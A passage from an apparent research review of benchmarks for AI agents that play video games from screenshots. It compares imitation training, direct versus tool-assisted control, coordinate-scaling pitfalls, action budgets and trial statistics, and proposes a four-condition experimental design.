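Zhou and colleagues first train the agent by imitation. They collected 25 successful expert runs for each of 45 tasks, which together contain 598,700 steps but only about 8.3 hours of game time. A model about a hundred times the size of the agent then added a written rationale and goal to each step. When it played the games itself, this larger model succeeded in 16.0% of its attempts and never completed a task in three of the nine games, while the experts succeeded in 93.0% of theirs.

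Because of these explanations, the action made up just 1.4% of the text the agent had to learn to produce, so ordinary training would mostly have rewarded it for writing good explanations. Zhou and colleagues gave the action, rationale and goal equal weight, so the action counted for a third in training. They also placed the action first, so that during play the agent can stop writing as soon as it has chosen what to do.

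A second imbalance came from waiting. In 93.2% of steps, the expert changed nothing, so an agent could match it most of the time by never pressing a key. The training therefore gives each step the weight

*w* = max(*w*ₘᵢₙ, *γ*ⁱ, *γ*ᵐ⁻ⁱ),

where *i* is the number of steps since the last change of input, *m* is the number from that change to the next one, *γ* is a number below 1, and *w*ₘᵢₙ is a minimum weight. Suppose that *γ* is 0.9 and the agent should wait two seconds, or 40 steps, before jumping over a trap. A step in the middle has a weight of about 0.12, unless the minimum is higher, while the last step before the jump has a weight of 0.9. The agent thus learns most from the moments that determine when to jump.

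Imitation alone also teaches the agent little about recovering from mistakes, because an expert rarely gets into trouble and its runs contain few examples of recovery. After one mistake, the agent may reach a situation unlike any in its training data and make a worse mistake. In the last stage, the agent therefore plays for itself while the expert program indicates what it would do in each situation. The training gives more weight to moments when an error would have serious consequences, and rewards the agent for matching the expert's choices.

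The trained agent succeeded in 57.8% of attempts and completed 34 of the 45 tasks at least once, while the best untrained open model completed 16. This is strong evidence that training can greatly improve play from the screen, even in a small model. However, Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on the same nine games and 45 tasks it had trained on, with new random starting conditions, so the result is not evidence that it would beat the larger models in a game it had never practised.

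#### Help that ends before the test

Apprentice needed access to hidden state only during training. The expert chooses an action from the full state *s*, while the agent chooses from its observation *f*(*s*) in both training and testing. The agent's score is therefore a direct-control score, even though tools assisted its training. VPT is similar, because the model that labelled its videos had access to later frames but the agent did not.

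StarBench's detector also required training, but it still runs during the test, and without it the model would have to find the enemies itself. Apprentice uses its experts only during training, so removing them afterward does not change how the agent plays.

Help in training still affects what a score means. The experts are based on their authors' understanding of each game, and someone has to write another for each new game. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier agents, including Lumine, for relying on game-specific harnesses, but their own method moves much of that game-specific work into training. It also requires access to the game's internal state, which most commercial games don't provide. Lumine's method needs only recordings of people playing.

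Hidden state can also make an expert hard to copy. If an expert program jumps because of an obstacle not yet on screen, an agent that sees only the screen cannot tell this moment from one in which jumping is a mistake. At best, it can learn how often jumping is right in such moments. The method should work best in games where the screen shows nearly everything that matters.

Save and restore functions can also help in training. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) describes LightAct, which returns to a saved moment, tries different actions and estimates the value of each by playing on from it four times, for up to ten actions each time. LightAct restores saved moments only to learn, whereas UCT, the search method tried on Atari games, did so during the test.

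This method raised Qwen3.5-9B's progress in GameWorld from 28.8% to 41.8%, about the same as the best agent in GameWorld's original tests. The model, the benchmark and the limit of 100 decisions stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of training much better than Lumine does. Progress rose by 23.9 points in puzzles and 19.0 in platform games, but by only 4.6 in runners, where timing matters most. The model apparently used named actions, so most of the gain probably came from choosing better moves.

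### General models in GTAGym

GTAGym shows what current models can do without such training. Its tasks come from missions in *Grand Theft Auto V*, a commercial open-world crime game. Chen and colleagues split 75 missions into smaller tasks and rebuilt 103 of these outside the game, in a browser-based 3D environment with simpler surroundings. Another 47 tasks test shooting and sniping on images from the original game.

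The models receive screenshots and control the keyboard and mouse, and can hold keys for up to one second at a time. The 3D environment pauses while they generate their next action. A program checks whether they succeeded by reading the environment's internal state, which the models don't receive. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the six models, run with OpenAI's Codex harness, which summarises long histories.

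| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving on foot | 100 | 79.2 | 54.2 | 100 |
| Moving indoors | 100 | 70.8 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Moving in water | 100 | 84.8 | 57.6 | 100 |
| Vertical movement | 100 | 60.0 | 46.7 | 100 |
| Following a target | 94.4 | 55.6 | 27.8 | 100 |
| Driving | 71.7 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 90.0 |
| Intercepting a target | 41.0 | 0 | 0 | 82.1 |
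| Evading pursuers | 25.0 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 81.3 |
| Flying | 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 45.8 |
| Shooting | 73.6 | 62.5 | 73.6 | 88.9 |
| Sniping | 81.2 | 30.4 | 36.2 | 95.7 |
| All 150 tasks | 70.9 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 89.8 |

GPT-6 Astra matched people in four types of movement, so a general-purpose model can now turn screenshots into effective key presses without practising a particular game. It did much worse when it had to fly, escape or intercept a moving target. These tasks require constant correction. The pause makes them only partly easier, because the model still has to judge speed from still images and predict what will happen while it holds a key.

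The limits on actions may contribute to these failures. A model has at most 300 rounds in a 3D task. These give it five minutes of play if it holds a key for a full second each round, but only 30 seconds if it corrects its course every tenth of a second. Lumine, by contrast, can change its input 30 times per second for as long as it plays.

The harness also affected the results. All six models scored between 0.9 and 10.0 points higher with Codex than with a simpler harness, even though with Codex they had to read the instructions from the first screenshot instead of receiving them as text. The most likely reason is that Codex handled the history better. The simpler harness kept at most ten recent rounds in the 3D tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success rate at interception rose from 5.1% to 41.0% with Codex, although that result varied widely between runs.

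When playing from the screen, GPT-6 Astra did far worse in LiveCraft than in GTAGym. GTAGym's tasks are short and have a single clear goal. A LiveCraft stage can last two hours and requires the agent to keep working after setbacks, so controlling the game well for a few minutes is evidently not enough.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training in the simplified environment improves performance in the real game. They trained Qwen3.8-27B there by reinforcement learning on automatically generated tasks that involved moving on foot. Its success rate on tasks in *Grand Theft Auto V* rose from 15% to 23%.

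## What a fair comparison must hold fixed

StarBench includes a table classifying earlier benchmarks by interface. Zhang and colleagues label observations as pixels, text or both, and actions as low-level (clicks and key presses) or high-level (scripted commands, calls to the game's program and macros). Several of these labels differ from the descriptions in the benchmarks' own papers.

The table labels the NetHack Learning Environment "high", but Küttler and colleagues explain that the game takes individual key presses. The label may be there because an agent sends them through a programming interface instead of the operating system. By that standard the Atari environment should be "high" too, but the table lists it as "low". A separate column already records whether actions go to a real game window.

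MiniHack has the labels "text" and "high". It uses NetHack's keys, and Samvelyan and colleagues also offer pixel images.

Cradle has the labels "pixels and text" and "high". *Cradle* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that receives only video of the screen and sends keyboard and mouse operations. The model itself reads any text in the video, although added detectors help it find objects. "High" is partly right, because the model acts through short programs that bundle key presses. It writes some of these programs itself. Others can be supplied ready-made, and only those are outside help.

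A single row also cannot describe a benchmark with several interfaces. BALROG's label, "pixels and text", fits only one of its two tracks. The *StarCraft II* row does not distinguish its three interfaces, and MineDojo and Voyager share a row although Voyager received no images. The table below gives each interface its own row.

| Case | Observation | Hidden state | Action | Clock | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
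| StarBench, direct | Screenshot | None | Click and key press | Turn-based | Game's result or score |
| StarBench, all tools | Screenshot, detected objects, OCR text | None | Character, move and target | Turn-based | Game's result or score |
| AtariBench | Frames, notices of points and lost lives | None | One to ten joystick actions | Paused | Game's score |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | Data on units in the camera's view | None reported | Game commands at a limited rate | Real time | Match results |
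| NetHack Learning Environment | Symbols, status, messages, inventory | None that a player cannot look up | Key press | Turn-based | Game's score |
| BALROG with images | Picture and description | None reported | Named action | Waits for the agent | Tasks or milestones; in NetHack, estimated chance of winning |
| LiveCraft, Screen | Screenshot | None | Keys and mouse for up to 20 seconds | Both | Program that reads the game's state |
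| LiveCraft, Basic tools | Text | Possibly what lies behind the character | Named action | Both | The same program |
| LiveCraft, Macro tools | Text | All loaded blocks, even buried ones | Macro or named action | Both | The same program |
| GameWorld, keys | Screenshot | None | One key press or click | Paused; real time in a variant | Program that reads the game's state |
| GameWorld, named actions | Screenshot | None | One named action | Paused; real time in a variant | The same program |
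| Fable 5 in Hu's *FireRed* run | Screenshot and own notes | None | Button presses | Paused | Badges won |
| Lumine 2 | Screen images | None | Keys and mouse | Real time | Story completed and time taken |

Even agents that play from the screen differ in how much time one action covers, from a tenth of a second in AtariBench to 20 seconds in LiveCraft.

### Help with seeing and help with acting

An experiment should test all four combinations of observation and action, because the benefit of one kind of help can depend on the other, as it did in LiveCraft.

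The two kinds of help also overlap in StarBench. The detector gives the software a box to click on, but Zhang and colleagues can also turn its output into text about the enemies and add that to the prompt, so the runs without OCR may have kept some help with seeing. A test of named actions alone would keep the detector's output out of the prompt. To test text alone, the prompt would include "enemy 2, healer, 8% health" but not the healer's coordinates, since an agent that can copy coordinates doesn't have to find the target.

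EviCraft's results are a reason to limit both the text and the tools to what the screen displays. A person can check this by trying to write down the same facts from full-size screenshots. Facts that nobody can get from the screenshots are probably hidden state.

### Image size and coordinates

Models can receive the same screenshot at different sizes. Anthropic says the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions is a mismatch between the image a model receives and the scale the harness uses.

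*GUI-Primitives* reports that three companies' services shrank large screenshots without notice and returned coordinates for the smaller image. On ScreenSpot-Pro, 1,297 of Claude Sonnet's 1,581 answers needed rescaling. GPT-5 answered (662, 541) for a target whose box ran from (1774, 1586) to (2113, 1618) on a 3840 × 2160 screen.

The explanation given is that the service had shrunk the image to 1,024 pixels across, but that width does not account for GPT-5's answer. Multiplying the answer's coordinates by 3840/1024, or 3.75, gives (2483, 2029), about 370 pixels to the right of the box and 410 below it. The answer would fall inside the box only if the image had been between 1,284 and 1,310 pixels wide. Either the image had a different size or GPT-5 pointed at the wrong place, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone. *GUI-Primitives* avoids this guesswork by shrinking every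 image to a known size before sending it.

Models also use different coordinate scales. Gemini gives coordinates on a 1000 × 1000 grid, which the harness then converts, according to Google's developer guide, *Computer use*. In the earlier example of the mage and the healer, the healer stands at (1410, 419) on a 1920 × 1080 screen. Three models that use different scales could all point at the healer correctly but give different coordinates.

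| Scale | Answer | Conversion | Click | Click if the harness reads the answer as screen pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of a 1456 × 819 image | (1069, 318) | × 1920/1456, × 1080/819 | (1410, 419) | (1069, 318) |
| Grid from 0 to 1000 | (734, 388) | × 1920/1000, × 1080/1000 | (1409, 419) | (734, 388) |
| Fractions of the screen | (0.734, 0.388) | × 1920, × 1080 | (1409, 419) | Top left corner |

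A harness that infers the scale from the coordinates can make the error harder to notice. The instructions in *OpenGCUA* (2026), a project on computer-using agents, specify coordinates on a grid from 0 to 1000. If either number exceeds 1000, the software silently treats both as pixels. A model that wrongly answers in pixels would therefore still hit the healer at (1410, 419). But both of the knight's coordinates, (510, 419), are below 1000, so the software would treat them as grid positions and click at (979, 453) instead. The model would seem able to hit only enemies on the right of the screen.

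StarBench, as described, may have a coordinate conversion error. The model must give coordinates in pixels of the 1920 × 1080 screen, but the harness shrinks the screenshot for each model and scales the coordinates back up. If a model followed the instruction and the harness still scaled its coordinates, a correct click on the healer would move from (1410, 419) to (1859, 553). The harness also moves clicks that fall outside the screen to its edge, which would hide some of these errors. It is unknown whether this error occurred.

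Padding screenshots causes smaller errors. *PixelOne* (2026), a study of how models locate screen elements, tests two Qwen models on screenshots padded to multiples of 32 pixels. A 1080-pixel-high screen becomes 1088 pixels high, so a harness that converts the model's coordinates using 1080 instead of 1088 clicks up to 8 pixels too high. This rarely matters when the target is an enemy, but it can make the agent miss a thin button.

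Models can be less accurate at some image sizes even when coordinates are converted correctly. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy falls at resolutions a model did not see in training. Using one image size for all models would therefore favour those trained at that size. An evaluation of how much an interface matters to one model can use any suitable size, as long as it stays the same across interfaces.

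The best safeguard is a short pointing test on screenshots from the game itself, recording both the model's raw answers and the converted clicks. According to Anthropic, a consistent offset suggests a wrong scale, near misses suggest small targets or lost detail, and clicks on a different object suggest that the model misunderstood what to click.

### Legal moves, macros and budgets

A list of legal actions prevents the model from making some mistakes. In MiniHack, the simplest navigation tasks allow eight movements, while tasks about using objects allow 75 actions. If a puzzle requires two particular actions in a row, a random player gets them right once in 64 tries with eight options and once in 5,625 with 75. Each interface should therefore offer equivalent actions and treat illegal ones the same way. Küttler and colleagues also require researchers to report game settings such as automatic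 item pickup, which performs an action for the player.

Counting a macro as one step lets an agent that uses macros take far more game actions under the same step limit. In LiveCraft with a paused clock, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 358 model turns per stage when playing from the screen, 349 with Basic tools and 27 with Macro tools. A limit of 100 turns would have cut short most of the screen and Basic runs but barely affected the Macro runs.

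Limits on time and tokens can also bias a comparison. Xie and colleagues allowed two hours of real time per stage. In that time, agents playing from the screen averaged 23 to 107 minutes of game time when the game kept running, but only 3 to 19 minutes when it paused. A token limit favours the interface with the shorter prompt.

The size of the budget also affects the gap between interfaces. In LiveCraft's real-time runs, agents playing from the screen averaged 17.1 points halfway through and 20.6 at the end. With Basic tools, they averaged 28.1 and 40.7. The gap grew from 11 points to 20 in the second half.

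For most games, the fairest main limit is on the amount of play, measured in game time or turns. Limits on model calls and tokens can then be high enough that agents rarely reach them. Reporting scores at several points in the run shows whether the gap between direct and tool-assisted control depends on when the run ends.

### Prompts and the clock

Named actions also give the model information about the game. StarBench's tool-assisted interface offers four moves, including a skill and the option to hold an ultimate for later. An agent under direct control does not get this information, so part of its disadvantage may come from not knowing the rules. Giving both agents the same explanation of the moves and controls would fix this. Ouyang and colleagues use one template for every model, with sections for rules, controls, the task and the answer format. The order of the prompt also matters,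 since Anthropic reports that Claude clicks more accurately when the instruction comes before the image.

Every interface must be tested under the same clock, and the result applies only to that clock. Averaged over LiveCraft's four systems, the gap between Screen and Basic tools was 20 points in real time and 44 when the game paused. Delays in the harness also affect the comparison. The software in *OpenGCUA* waits half a second after each mouse or keyboard call, so an agent that needs four calls spends two seconds just waiting. That delay can be fatal in a game that keeps running, though it is harmless in a turn-based battle.

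### How small errors add up

Suppose an episode requires 30 clicks and each succeeds independently 95% of the time. The chance that all 30 succeed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% accuracy, it is about 74%. Two agents whose click accuracy differs by four percentage points can therefore differ by more than 50 points in completion rate. To complete 90% of episodes, an agent would need about 99.65% accuracy per click.

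This model doesn't apply when the agent can repeat a missed click. With one retry, each click succeeds 99.75% of the time and the agent completes about 93% of episodes. Retries help only if the agent notices the miss and the miss has not already changed the state of the game. In StarBench, for example, a missed click can lead to an attack on the default enemy.

The model also fails when errors are not independent. If the harness uses the wrong scale in 5% of episodes and all clicks in the other episodes are correct, accuracy per click is still 95%, but the agent completes 95% of episodes. If the agent always misses one particular icon, retries do not help, and the outcome depends on whether the episode requires that icon. A pointing test should therefore report accuracy for each kind of target and how often a second attempt succeeds.

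### What eight trials can establish

An exact 95% interval contains the win rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For no wins in StarBench's eight runs per task, the upper limit is the win rate *p* at which eight defeats in a row would have a 2.5% chance:

(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.025, so *p* = 36.9%

| Wins in eight trials | Observed win rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–36.9% |
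| 1 | 12.5% | 0.3–52.7% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 8.5–75.5% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 24.5–91.5% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 47.3–99.7% |
| 8 | 100% | 63.1–100% |

An agent with no wins in eight trials could still win a third of its fights in the long run. With no wins in 40 fights across all five bosses, the upper limit on its average win rate is 8.8%.

Eight trials are enough to detect very large differences. Against Cocolia, GPT-4o-mini won none of its eight fights under direct control and all eight with every tool. If the interface made no difference, a split this complete would occur about once in 6,400 experiments. With OCR removed, it won five of eight. A gap between five and eight wins would arise by chance about one time in five, so the evidence that OCR helped comes from all the bosses combined, not from this one. Küttler and colleagues ask for 1,000 NetHack games per result, which would give a margin of error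 of about three percentage points for a win rate near 50%.

Each run is more informative when the agent plays the same starting states under both interfaces. The comparison then uses only the states where the results differ. For example, an agent might win from 20 of 40 states under direct control, and from the same 20 plus eight more with tools. If the interfaces were equally good, the chance of all eight differences favouring the same one would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%. If the 20 and 28 wins came from two unrelated sets of 40 states, the chance of a gap at least this large would be about 10%.

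Pairing runs is hard in StarBench because *Honkai: Star Rail* is an online game that includes random events, such as critical hits, and changes with updates. Zhang and colleagues plan an emulator that replays recorded battles. It would give every agent identical screenshots but could not show the result of a move nobody made in the recording. Until the emulator is available, alternating direct and tool-assisted control between runs would at least prevent an update from affecting only one of them.

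### Floors, ceilings and random play

When every score is zero, as in StarBench's direct control, an improvement can go unnoticed. With all the tools, GPT-4o-mini won every fight against four of StarBench's five bosses, so results on those bosses could not show any benefit from a better detector. A comparison should therefore include tasks of varied difficulty and give credit for partial progress, so that scores under each interface can rise or fall.

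Random play can also score differently under each interface. StarBench's random player won two fights with tools, but nobody ran one that clicked at random on the screen. In *GUI-Primitives*, GPT-5's accuracy rose from about 30% to 87% when numbered marks on the two candidate targets replaced free clicking. Much of that rise could come from easier guessing, because a random choice between two marks is right half the time, while a random click rarely hits a small target.

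Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 9.2 points with marks, reaching about 40%, which is worse than guessing. It may often have failed to answer with a usable number. *GUI-Primitives* suggests instead that Opus already located targets well without marks, but a score that low makes this unlikely.

### A minimal design

The smallest experiment that separates help with seeing from help with acting has four conditions. StarBench already covers three of them, at least roughly.

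| | Keys and mouse | Named actions |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | Direct control | Tools without OCR, if the prompt contains no detector text |
| Screenshot and text | Missing | All tools |

Every condition should keep the screenshot, so that text adds to it instead of replacing it. The text should state only what the screen displays and omit target coordinates. Each named action should carry out one move that a player could make, without finding a route or choosing tactics.

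The model, reasoning effort, image size, memory, rules, tasks, starting states, clock and budget should be the same throughout. Pausing the clock is simplest, and a second set of runs in real time can measure the effect of speed. Before the main runs, the pointing test should confirm that the harness converts coordinates correctly, and a check of the OCR and detector should measure their error rates. A random player should complete the tasks in all four conditions.

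If text helps with both kinds of control, the model probably had trouble extracting information from the picture. If named actions help with and without text, it probably had trouble producing the right clicks or key presses. If the model still loses with accurate text and reliable named actions, the likely causes are poor decisions, poor memory or missing knowledge of the game.

Estimating the interaction takes many more runs than comparing two conditions. With win rates near 50% and 40 unpaired fights per condition, the interaction estimate has a margin of error of about 31 points. That is small enough to detect an effect as large as those of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in LiveCraft, but not an effect of 20 points. With 200 fights per condition, the margin is 14 points. Filling the gap in StarBench at its present scale would take 40 more boss fights per model.
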